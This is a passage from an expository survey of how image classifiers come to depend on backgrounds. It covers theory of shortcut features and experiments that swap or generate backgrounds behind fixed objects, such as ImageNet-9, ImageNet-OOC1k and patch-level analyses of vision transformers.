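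The correlation is impressive, but it partly results from how the experimenters estimated *L*. Because nobody can directly calculate the shortest description of a neural network's rule, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the excess errors the networks made before learning it. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory successfully predicts which of two features a network will use, but only after someone has measured how quickly networks learn each feature alone. Such measurements would be much harder to make for photographs, where shape and scenery each consist of many overlapping clues.

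### Dependence that remains when margins are controlled

Geometric skew works through the max-margin classifier, so training methods that do not maximize margins might avoid the problem. Researchers have tried this by penalizing large outputs, which reduces how much the network gains from increasing its margins. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that this penalty is not enough to avoid the problem.

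The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the output splits into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λᵢ. When the loss is the squared difference between output and label, the error along that pattern shrinks with training time *t* as *e*^(−ηλᵢ*t*), where η is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

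Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on clusters of points, with large clusters for the majority groups and small ones for the minority groups. If the centres of the clusters are about equally far from zero, large clusters produce large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut quickly. The shortcut also has more influence after training has finished. When the centres lie at right angles to each other, at a distance of 1 from zero, and all clusters have variance σ², the final weight on the direction of a cluster that contains a share π of the data is, apart from its sign,

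π / (σ² + π)

Suppose each cluster contains either 45% or 5% of the data. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so a large cluster has about five times the influence of a small one. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which are nearly equal. The imbalance affects the trained network only because the examples within a cluster differ from each other.

This result is for the squared loss, which does not reward ever larger margins. Lim and colleagues then considered the usual classification loss with a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the balance between features approaches the one under the squared loss, which still favours the shortcut. So maximizing margins cannot be the only cause of the dependence on the background, and we should not expect methods that only limit margins to remove it.

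The researchers also looked for the same pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18, using photographs of birds and faces. In the training set of the bird collection, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. On both collections, the labels suggested by the shortcut aligned better with the kernel's leading patterns than the correct labels did. This support is limited because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. They also note that a feature that is learned faster may not have more influence. In their linear theory, a feature with larger values is learned faster but ends up with a smaller weight.

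### From toy settings to photographs

The accounts agree most clearly that exceptions, such as cows on sand, matter. In the four-point data, every cow looks the same, so even a tiny minority of exceptions removes the background from the max-margin classifier. Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion for clusters with almost no variance. Once examples vary, a small minority contains too few difficult cases to correct the classifier. The XOR theorem and the description-length account are also consistent with each other. As the minority share approaches zero, the background rule needs almost no corrections, so the amount of data needed to replace it grows without limit. On either account, a few thousand varied photographs of cows on sand would help much more than a million more photographs of cows on grass.

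Researchers agree less about whether the background has to be simpler than the object. The failures in the collages and the XOR model depend on that difference, but geometric and statistical skew produce the failure without it. These findings are compatible if any of several causes is sufficient, as Nagarajan and colleagues concluded. The disagreement about what to change is more awkward. The statistical-skew account suggests training for longer, but Teney and colleagues found that longer training returned their networks to the simple feature. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression model, a ridge penalty increases dependence on the background until the penalty is very strong, when it shrinks all of the model's outputs. In the description-length account, more data removes one kind of shortcut and introduces another. Each prediction holds under its own assumptions, and an engineer with a collection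 of photographs will usually not know which assumptions apply.

Unlike in all of these settings, a network classifying photographs doesn't receive the object and the background as separate inputs. It has to build both from the same pixels, often after pretraining on a much larger collection. Pretraining could reduce the problem, as Marty and colleagues expect from their theory, because a network that already recognizes animal shapes needs fewer new examples to use them. But the pretrained ResNet-18 that Lim and colleagues tested still relied on the shortcut, and the method that made a small network use the vehicles in a collage gave no clear benefit in larger networks.

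It seems reasonable to expect the direction of the main effects to carry over, so a stronger correlation, rarer exceptions and harder objects should all increase a classifier's dependence on the scene. But none of the theories can predict the size of these effects, such as how many cows a particular photograph classifier will mislabel when sand replaces the grass.

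## Swapping the background behind a fixed object

Researchers therefore measure the size of the effect by experiment. The basic counterfactual test has five steps:

1. Cut out the object by marking which pixels belong to it.
2. Choose a new background, for example from a photograph of the same class, from one of a random class, or by searching for the one that causes most errors.
3. Paste the object onto the new background, or have an image generator paint new scenery around it.
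4. Run the model on both pictures.
5. Compare the two labels.

Researchers usually report the change in accuracy over a set of pictures, which can be much smaller than the share of labels that changed. If new backgrounds turn 10% of the model's labels from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 6 points, although at least 14% of the labels have changed.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

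The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* by Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020). Its photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled pictures in 1,000 classes that most image classifiers of the time were trained on. The researchers merged 370 of those classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each of the nine has 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs. The researchers used a program called GrabCut to trace the outline of each object, and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then made seven altered versions of ImageNet-9.

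| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class on the list |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Blacked out with a box | Unchanged |
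| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of the background | Unchanged |

It would be natural to compare Original with Mixed-Rand, but pasting does damage of its own. It leaves rough edges and sometimes a fringe of the old scenery. Mixed-Same pictures have the same flaws, but their backgrounds still suggest the right class. The background gap is therefore accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. These are the scores for one type of network, ResNet-50, after training on three different sets of photographs:

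| Test version | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on a set four times as large | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 73.8% | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 20.2 points | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. The last two columns show why the Mixed-Same control matters. Both networks lose about 20 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but the network trained on all of ImageNet has already lost 13.9 of those points on Mixed-Same, compared with 6.4 for the other network. Without Mixed-Same, the two networks would seem to depend on the background equally.

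Cut edges explain only part of the loss on Mixed-Same. A dog cut out of a living room may be pasted onto snow from another dog's photo, and a model that links breeds with places could lose accuracy as a result. The gap therefore captures only the background's influence that depends on the nine broad classes. It also combines the help from a fitting background with the harm from a misleading one, without showing how large each is.

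The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across the five trained on the fourfold set, which covers only the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suspected that training a network to distinguish 1,000 classes forces it to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog may appear against the same background. But when they split the nine classes into 144, the gap shrank by just 2.3 points. In another experiment, training sets that differed in size by a factor of 16 produced almost the same gap. This suggests that collecting several times as many ordinary photographs may do little to narrow the gap, though it doesn't refute the description-length account, in which more data helps only over a certain range.

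### Classifying the background alone

A background can mislead a model only if it carries information about the label. To measure this, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the box around the object in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on what was left. It picked the right one of the 1,000 classes 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the researchers merged the classes into 127, the network scored 41.7% on backgrounds and human volunteers scored 18.4%. With only the object visible, the volunteers scored 81.3% and a network trained on objects scored 75.3%.

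The comparison on backgrounds favours the network because it was trained on 289,031 pictures with the object removed. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs classified only 3.8% of the backgrounds correctly when choosing among all 1,000 classes. The first network's 14.4% therefore shows how much a network can learn from scenery when it has nothing else to learn from, and a network may learn much less about scenery from ordinary training. The 3.8% may understate what the second network had learned about scenery, because it had never seen photographs with large black rectangles in them.

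With nine broad classes, ordinary training picks up most of the class information in backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on backgrounds, and these were right about 40 to 50% of the time on both backgrounds and ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. A ResNet-50 trained on the tiled backgrounds of Only-BG-T scored 50.3% on them, not much better than the 40.5% scored by one trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs.

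Some of this accuracy comes from the covered area rather than the scenery. That area shows roughly how big the object was, and an insect usually takes up a different share of a photograph than a vehicle. A network trained on objects against black, with no scenery, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. No-FG is even less suitable for measuring the effect of scenery, because the black hole has the shape of the object. Networks trained on it reached 70.9% on similar pictures but only 48.9% on ordinary photographs. The basic finding also holds for newer models, since all 35 classifiers in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) beat chance on backgrounds alone.

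Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many photographs a model can classify only with the help of the background. For each test photograph, they checked whether the model correctly classified the original, the Mixed-Rand version (which stood in for the object alone) and the tiled background. For about 35% of photographs, the model trained on ImageNet-9 was right on the original but wrong on the Mixed-Rand version. The model could classify some of these from the background alone but needed both the object and the background for others.

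The 35% probably overstates how many photographs need their background, because a Mixed-Rand picture also has cut edges and a background that may suggest another class. The same model lost 12 points between Original and Mixed-Same, where the background still suggested the right class, so the pasting alone may have caused the errors on many of these photographs. In an ordinary test, the background helps much more often than it hurts, since only about 3% of photographs were misclassified on their original background but classified correctly on a random one.

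### Why better models use the background more and resist it better

Among five ImageNet-trained networks tested in 2020, those that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate on backgrounds alone. The weakest, MobileNetV3, scored 15.7% on Only-BG-T, and the strongest scored 20.6%. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose much more, from 56.1% to 77.6%, and the background gap fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points. ResNet-50 had the smallest gap, though it was not the most accurate network.

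The log-odds sum from the cow and camel example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that in a weak model, the animal's pixels favor "cow" by 3 to 1 and the sand favors "camel" by 2 to 1. The odds for a cow on sand are then 3 to 2 for "cow", a probability of 0.60. A better model extracts more evidence from both parts, say 20 to 1 from the animal and 4 to 1 from the sand. With the animal removed, it gives "camel" a higher probability than the weak model does (0.80 against 0.67). With the animal present, the odds are 5 to 1 for "cow", and the probability rises to 0.83 because the evidence from the animal has grown more than the evidence from the sand.

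Results from 2026 suggest that large-scale pretraining shrinks the gap but does not close it. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training an image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers, on about 92 million captioned pictures. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output, using the original ImageNet-9 photographs. Accuracy was 89 to 91% on Mixed-Same and 77 to 80% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.1 to 12.1 points. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 had a gap of 20.2 points in 2020. The 2026 encoders are of moderate size, and the largest models from that year could do better.

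The researchers concluded that their method, LeVLJEPA, was the least sensitive to the background, because it lost the least accuracy between Original and Mixed-Rand. But that drop includes the damage from pasting. SigLIP, an established method, had a slightly smaller background gap, at 11.1 points to LeVLJEPA's 11.3, though the difference is too small to rank them. LeVLJEPA's smaller drop between Original and Mixed-Rand comes mostly from losing less accuracy to pasting.

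### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

Random backgrounds measure the average case. For the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the model label the object with the background's class, and found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. This test is stricter than counting errors because the wrong label has to match the new background. Unlike the background gap, it therefore tests the direction condition as well as sensitivity.

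The figure is the share of objects for which at least one background fooled the model, not the model's error rate. A search over many backgrounds will find a harmful one even if such backgrounds are rare. If each of 1,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.2% chance of fooling the model on a given object, at least one would succeed for about 86% of objects. The actual risk is concentrated in a few backgrounds. Most insect backgrounds seldom fooled the model, but the most effective one caused it to classify up to 52% of pictures of other objects as insects.

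Searching separately for each object also produces a different test for each model, which makes the results hard to compare. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used one difficult set of backgrounds for every model. The experiment used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, with 100 cut-outs or background pictures of each, from COCO, a public photograph collection. A pairing assigns each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, then tested it on 20 other classifiers with new photographs.

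Fourteen of those 20 classifiers passed a check for pasting damage. Their average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, and a repeat with a third set of photographs gave a similar drop. So backgrounds that are hard for some classifiers tend to be hard for others. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy lost more accuracy, which fits the trend that Xiao and colleagues found. However, changing the pairing did not reverse any reliable ranking between two classifiers, so the harder test would have added little for someone who only wanted to pick the better of two models.

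Most of the drop came from a few combinations, especially airplanes in front of buildings and trucks in front of the sea. A learned link between objects and scenes is a plausible cause for the trucks, since only 2% of COCO's truck photographs show the sea. It explains the airplanes less well, because 37% of COCO's airplane photographs show a building, although the proportions may differ in ImageNet, which the classifiers were trained on. Another possible cause is that windows and straight edges make an airplane's outline harder to find. The background would then affect the label even if the classifiers had not learned to link buildings with another class.

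### Small and off-centre objects

In ImageNet photographs, the object is usually near the middle and its box fills about half of the picture on average. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested what happens when neither is true. For their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out the box around each object and filled the hole with a program that paints in missing parts of pictures. They then resized the box and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, either on its own repaired background or on one from another photograph. The most accurate of the five classifiers they tested, ConvNeXt-Base, got 85.9% of the unaltered photographs right. Its scores on the pasted ones were:

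| Box's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

For centred objects, a random background lowered accuracy by 12 points at the largest object size and by 39 at the smallest, an increase that the log-odds sum predicts. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy on both kinds of background but did not consistently widen the difference between them. Position therefore affects dependence on the background much less than size does.

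Backgrounds with strong links to a class lowered accuracy far more. The researchers picked ten classes that the model could often identify from the background alone, such as snorkel, gondola and volleyball. They then placed objects from ten other classes, mostly dog breeds, on those backgrounds. ConvNeXt-Base classified 45.4% correctly when the objects were largest and in the centre, and 1.0% when they were smallest and in the corner. On the objects' own backgrounds, it classified 83.2% and 38.6% correctly.

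Part of the effect may come from pasting whole boxes. A box includes a strip of the original scenery, which more or less blends in with the object's own background but stands out as a rectangle on any other. When Fatima and colleagues cut along the object's outline instead, the accuracy lost to a random background still grew as centred objects got smaller, but less steeply, from 25 points at the largest size to 32 at the smallest. However, the outlines were often wrong for thin objects such as insects, and accuracy was lower throughout. In both versions, recognition depends more on the background when objects are small, but how much more differs between them.

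The smallest objects also come close to failing the irrelevance condition. A box that covers 6% of these pictures is only 56 pixels wide, which for some of the 1,000 classes may be too small to tell one kind of dog or beetle from another.

### Generated backgrounds

Pasted pictures look artificial, so researchers now often have an image generator paint the new background. In *ObjectCompose* by Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), one model traces the object and another writes a caption for the photograph. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step under the guidance of a text, then repaints everything outside the object. Changing the text changes the scenery. The researchers started with 30,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the 5,505 with a clear boundary and an accurate outline. Seven common classifiers then had the following average accuracies:

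| Background | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 98.3% |
| Repainted from a text naming only the object's class | 95.8% |
| Repainted from the photograph's own caption | 92.1% |
| Repainted in a vivid colour | 85.2% |
| Repainted with a texture | 80.2% |

The drops of 13 and 18 points for colours and textures overstate the effect of a typical new background, because the researchers reported the worst of several texts for each. They had also selected photographs that these classifiers already labeled correctly, so almost any change could only lower the score. Repainting the background from the photograph's own caption, which keeps the scene similar, lowered the score by 6 points. This gives a rough estimate of the effect of editing itself.

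The small drop for texts that name the object's class may come from clues in the new backgrounds rather than from robustness to background changes. A generator given the text "a picture of a goldfish" may fill the background with things that suggest goldfish. When the researchers covered the objects, CLIP models still named the right class 34.6% of the time on these backgrounds, compared with 20.1% on the original ones. With the objects visible, CLIP's average accuracy rose from 79.1% on the original backgrounds to 82.9% on the new ones. On colour and texture backgrounds, accuracy was only about 6% once the objects were covered.

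Malik and colleagues also used the generator to search for harmful backgrounds. They repeatedly adjusted its internal description of the scene to increase a ResNet-50's error, using the outline to preserve the object. On 1,000 photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the average across all seven classifiers fell from 97.7% to 21.7%. These backgrounds may be scenes that no camera could record, so the results are evidence about deliberate attacks more than about real photographs of objects in unusual places, such as cows on beaches.

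An earlier method, LANCE, can change the object along with the background. A language model rewrites a photograph's caption, and an image generator edits the whole photograph to match. Accuracy was 12.3 points lower on LANCE's pictures than on the originals. Malik and colleagues then masked the background in both sets, so that the classifiers saw only the objects. Average accuracy still fell from 84.35% on the original objects to 71.57% on the edited ones. The new backgrounds cannot have caused this 12.8-point drop, which shows that LANCE had changed the objects too. The two drops may not measure exactly the same errors, but damage to the objects could account for nearly all of the apparent effect of the background.

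### What a valid swap must hold constant

A swap is evidence of context leakage only if the background is the only relevant change. The object must keep its pixels, size and position, which can be checked by masking the background in both versions, as in the test of LANCE. Malik and colleagues found that the generator sometimes extended a small object into the area around it, so they preferred photographs with large objects and made the protected area slightly wider than the object. The wider area prevents distortion but also preserves a thin rim of the old background.

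The edit itself must not change the label either. Li tested this by pasting each object back into its own photograph. Li excluded from the main result any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800, which removed 6 of the 20 classifiers on the new photographs. The average drop hardly changed when Li included them, or when Li blurred the cut edge or trimmed a pixel from it. Mixed-Same also controls for the edit, but less strictly, because it replaces the scene too.

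Generated pictures need a version of this control that covers the whole image, since a generator leaves subtle traces everywhere. For edits to objects and their arrangement, the researchers in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had the generator reproduce the unedited photographs as well, so that both sides of the comparison had the same traces. A generator also has its own biases, and may add typical objects to a scene without being prompted to. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and models describe scenes after an object is removed. To rule out the effect of such biases, it repeated its edits with a second generator of a very different design, and the main result remained.

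The new background should not contain another object that could also be labelled. If a generator adds a dog beside the cat, a model that answers "dog" is not clearly wrong. Malik and colleagues argued that this was not a serious problem in their pictures. The accuracy of EVA-CLIP, a more carefully trained relative of CLIP, fell from 95.8% to 88.3% on coloured backgrounds, but recovered to 93.0% when the class descriptions also mentioned a colourful background. This suggests that the model could usually still find the object, but ruling out other objects in the backgrounds requires inspecting the pictures.

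Researchers who inspect the pictures usually reject some. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discard a pair if the edit failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. In the study that reproduced its unedited photographs, the researchers kept only 110 of 302 candidates for edits to the number of objects, and 80 of 158 for edits to the direction an object faced. If simple scenes pass inspection more often, the final test will contain too few of the cluttered scenes in which an object is hardest to recognize.

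Even when the background is swapped cleanly, measuring only how much the model's score changes can mislead. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examined 72 models on pairs of ImageNet-9 pictures with the same object and different backgrounds. The method reveals both pictures gradually and tracks the difference between the model's scores for them. Some differences grow towards the final one, and some temporarily point the other way. Others are large while the pictures are incomplete but vanish once both are fully visible, so they are weak evidence of how the model treats a complete picture. Revealing the same pictures in a different way raised the total response by nearly 80%. Almost none of the increase came from differences that agreed with the final one, while the differences that vanish more than quadrupled. Explanation methods that gradually blank or blur a picture may therefore indicate strong dependence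 on a background that barely affects the final answer.

It also helps to record which wrong labels the model gives, because a drop in accuracy alone does not show whether they match the new scenery.

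## How recognition falls as object and scene grow less alike

The background gap in ImageNet-9 compares only two kinds of background, and the random kind mixes scenes that nearly suit the object with scenes that don't suit it at all. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig placed backgrounds on a scale of how well they suit the object and measured how accuracy changes along it.

To build their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, the researchers removed the object from each of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used a program to fill the hole. A person chose the area to remove, repeated the step if necessary, and kept only the backgrounds that passed inspection. The researchers also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. Any object can be placed on any background, which allows about 14 million pairs. The main experiment used 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 groups of scenes, and up to four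 objects per class, making 953,862 pictures. The researchers placed each object at a random position, and objects covered about 10% of the picture on average.

### Distance between classes

An ImageNet classifier ends in a layer that holds one list of weights for each of the 1,000 classes. To score a class, it multiplies the class's weights by the features it has computed from the picture and adds up the results. Two classes with similar weights therefore get high scores from similar features. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the weight lists of classes *i* and *j*, the distance between the classes is

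*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the class of the original object. Other birds rank close to "hen", for example, and weapons rank close to "holster".

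All 35 models in the experiment, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 furthest, with drops of about 9 to 19 points depending on the model. The decline must be steeper near at least one end of the range, because a straight line fitted to a typical model's results falls by only 0.93 points per 100 ranks, or about 9 points over the whole range.

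A rough calculation suggests why this distance should matter. Suppose every weight list has length 1, and a background adds an amount *c* to the features in the direction of its own class *j*. The score of class *j* then rises by *c*, and the score of the object's class *i* rises by *c* × cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ). The lead of *i* over *j* shrinks by *c* × *D*ᵢⱼ, which is larger for more distant classes. Real backgrounds add many other features too, but they seem to favour classes near the object's. When the models mislabeled a background with no object in it, about 25% of the wrong labels were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

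### Is the decline real?

Eight of the ten classifiers that defined the distances were also among the 35 tested models, so the result could be circular. Those eight lost 15.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, but the 21 models from unrelated families still lost 13.3. Bersch and colleagues also computed new distances from three networks that learned their features without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE), after training a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each. Accuracy again fell as distance increased, by 8 to 12 points.

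Other measures of distance gave different curves. When the researchers counted the steps between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, accuracy first fell with the number of steps and then rose. With distances between class names in CLIP's text encoder, average accuracy also fell at first but ended above its starting value, although CLIP's own accuracy still declined overall. In the cleanest comparison, which used DINOv2 features, distances from a classifier trained on those features gave a 10-point decline, while distances based on how closely the classes' photographs resembled each other gave a U-shaped curve that ended about 2 points above its start. So recognition falls with the differences that classifiers use to separate the classes, but not consistently with differences in meaning. Bersch and colleagues have not checked whether people would rank the classes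 in a similar way.

Pasting could also produce a false decline if the objects at far ranks happened to be smaller or closer to the edge. The researchers checked 18 such properties and found almost no relation to rank. However, some cut-outs are hard to recognize on any background. Adjusting for the difficulty of each cut-out and background and for the object's size and position reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the raw decline seems to come from which objects appear at far ranks, rather than from how badly they match the scene. Adjusting for contrast at the cut edge changed almost nothing. No adjustment could fully separate the mismatch in class from other mismatches within a pair, such as a brightly lit object in a dim room.

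The average curve is a poor guide to any single background, because some backgrounds had the opposite effect. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance, strongly so on 25 of them. Natural scenes mostly made distant objects harder to recognize, while the backgrounds where accuracy rose were more often rooms, streets and other human surroundings. The researchers hypothesized that a forest or a seabed may favour a narrower set of objects than a living room does.

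### Found but lost

A network may mislabel an image because it never recognizes the object, because it recognizes the object but gives more weight to evidence from the background, or because it has enough evidence for the object but combines that evidence badly. To distinguish these causes, Bersch and colleagues examined the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

This network cuts a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a summary token, which starts out the same for every picture. In each of 12 layers, the tokens exchange information through attention, which determines how much each token takes from each of the others. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the summary token.

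The researchers applied the same classifier to the patch tokens as well, which gave them a top class for each of the 196 patches. They counted a patch as leaning towards the object if its top class was clearly closer to the object's class than to the background's. They then sorted 75,000 pictures into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Final label | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Correct | At least 20 give the object's class, and over 75% of those that lean either way lean towards the object |
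| Contested win | Correct | Weaker support for the object |
| Found but lost | Wrong | At least 20 give the object's class |
| No detection | Wrong | Fewer than 20 give the object's class |

The network labeled 57.2% of the pictures correctly. Another 14.1% were found but lost, and the remaining 28.7% had no detection. As object and background grew less alike, no-detection errors accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Found-but-lost errors, which made up a third of all errors, changed only modestly.

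In these cases, the network still came close to the right answer. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of them, and typically second. On average, about 54 patches gave the object's class by the end, compared with 142 in clean wins and 3.5 when there was no detection. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object while the summary token moved away from it. The summary token's closeness to the correct class, measured as 1 minus the distance between its top class and the correct one, fell from about 48% to 23%. Part of this fall occurs because the cases are all errors, so the summary token could have had the right class one layer earlier but not in the last layer.

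### Swapping the top two classes

If the correct class is usually second, a rule that sometimes swaps the top two classes could recover it. Bersch and colleagues noticed that the patches supporting the correct class often formed a compact cluster, while those supporting the wrong class were more scattered. Their rule made the swap when three things were true:

1. One layer before the end, the patches for the second class were closer together than those for the top class, by more than one patch width on average.
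2. The final scores of the two classes differed by less than 1.
3. The distance between the two classes was more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 other errors, but made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 4,249 pictures out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. This is an in-sample figure, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same pictures. The pictures also suit the rule unusually well, because each contains one compact, pasted object.

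A similar gain on new photographs would show that the patches contain useful information that the final label does not reflect. It would not show why the errors occur, because the rule does not change how the network itself combines patches. To show that this step causes the errors, an experimenter would have to change it, for example by stopping the summary token from taking information from background patches in the last layer, and check whether the network then gave the correct label.

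The researchers then applied the rule, with the same thresholds, to four other transformers:

| Model | Correct | Found but lost | No detection | Net gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 28.7% | 5.7 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 1.1 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 1.9 points |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 48.0% | 0.9 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% | 1.9 points |

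The gains were much smaller. On ViT-S/16, the rule spoiled more correct answers than it fixed found-but-lost errors, and it produced a net gain only because it also happened to fix other mistakes. ViT-RelPos-B/16 had the highest share of found-but-lost errors even though it averages its patches instead of using a summary token, so a faulty summary token can't be the general explanation.

### When the final score is an average

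Many image classifiers use global average pooling, which averages the features from all cells of a grid before computing the class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that if the classifier is linear, the score for the whole image is exactly the average of the scores it would give each cell:

image score = (1/*N*) × (score of cell 1 + … + score of cell *N*)

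In such a network, the background can outweigh the object. Suppose that in a grid of 49 cells, the six on a cow favour "cow" over "camel" by 10 points each, and the other 43 favour "camel" by 2 points each. The total is 60 − 86 = −26, so the label is "camel", although the evidence is far stronger in each cell that contains the animal.

Karjauv tested five ImageNet classifiers of this type. In about 94% of photographs, at least one cell that overlapped the object gave the correct class, while the label for the whole image was correct in only 78 to 85%. This test is lenient because one correct cell is enough. The correct class was also among the top five for the whole image in about 94% of photographs. The difference was larger on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. The label for the whole image was correct in 4 to 23% of those photographs,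 and at least one cell gave the correct class in 31 to 57%.

A cell can give the correct class using evidence from elsewhere in the picture. In Swin and MaxViT, two networks that use attention, at least one background cell gave the object's class in 89 to 90% of photographs. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 36 to 38%. In most photographs, information about the class had probably spread from the object to the background cells. The three convolutional networks, which have no attention, started lower, at 35 to 55%, and fell to 25 to 35%.

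Some backgrounds were enough to produce the correct class without the object. After Karjauv covered the ball in the basketball photographs, background cells in the networks with attention still gave "basketball" in 96 to 98% of them, apparently because of the players and the court. The class "bearskin", a tall fur hat, gave similar results in Swin and MaxViT, probably because of the military uniforms.

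Covering an object can also make a model predict that object where it previously didn't. In one photograph of a garden spider, a ResNet-50 classified cells on the web as "spider web", but some of these predictions changed to "garden spider" when Karjauv covered the spider. The same change occurred when Karjauv placed the cover over the empty web after an image generator had removed the spider, so the cover itself must have contributed to the change in this photograph.

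Information spreads between patches, so the 54 patches in a typical found-but-lost error are not 54 independent pieces of evidence. Many may repeat what a few patches on the object contributed. An object that covers 10% of a picture fills the equivalent of about 20 patches, yet 142 patches gave its class in a typical clean win, so most of those must have shown background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Background patches scored highest for similarity to the summary token, but masking more than half of all patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not lower accuracy. In another transformer, DINOv2, some background patches take information directly from the summary token, according to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026).

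### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They deleted one patch token at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell, instead of reading a class from each patch. A transformer can process a picture with missing tokens, so they did not have to cover anything with a black square. They then divided the largest fall from deleting a patch outside the object's box by the largest fall from deleting one inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

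For a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, the average ratio was 0.64 on photographs that all three tested networks classified correctly and 0.94 on those that at least one misclassified. Kang and colleagues concluded that errors involve more reliance on irrelevant features, but the difference depends on the size of the object. The ratios were 0.88 and 1.63 when the box covered at most 40 patches, and 0.51 and 0.39 when it covered more than 120. The surroundings therefore mattered most for small objects, and for large objects the harder photographs had the lower ratio.

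The classes with the highest ratios among correctly classified photographs were ping-pong ball, puck and space bar, with averages from 2.6 to 5.0. For a space bar, the measure counts the rest of the keyboard as background because it lies outside the box, though it is hardly misleading. The method can also miss evidence that appears twice, because deleting either patch leaves the other in place. Kang and colleagues had no set of known shortcuts to check their scores against, so a high ratio is a reason to inspect a photograph rather than proof of context leakage.

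### The right outline with the wrong name

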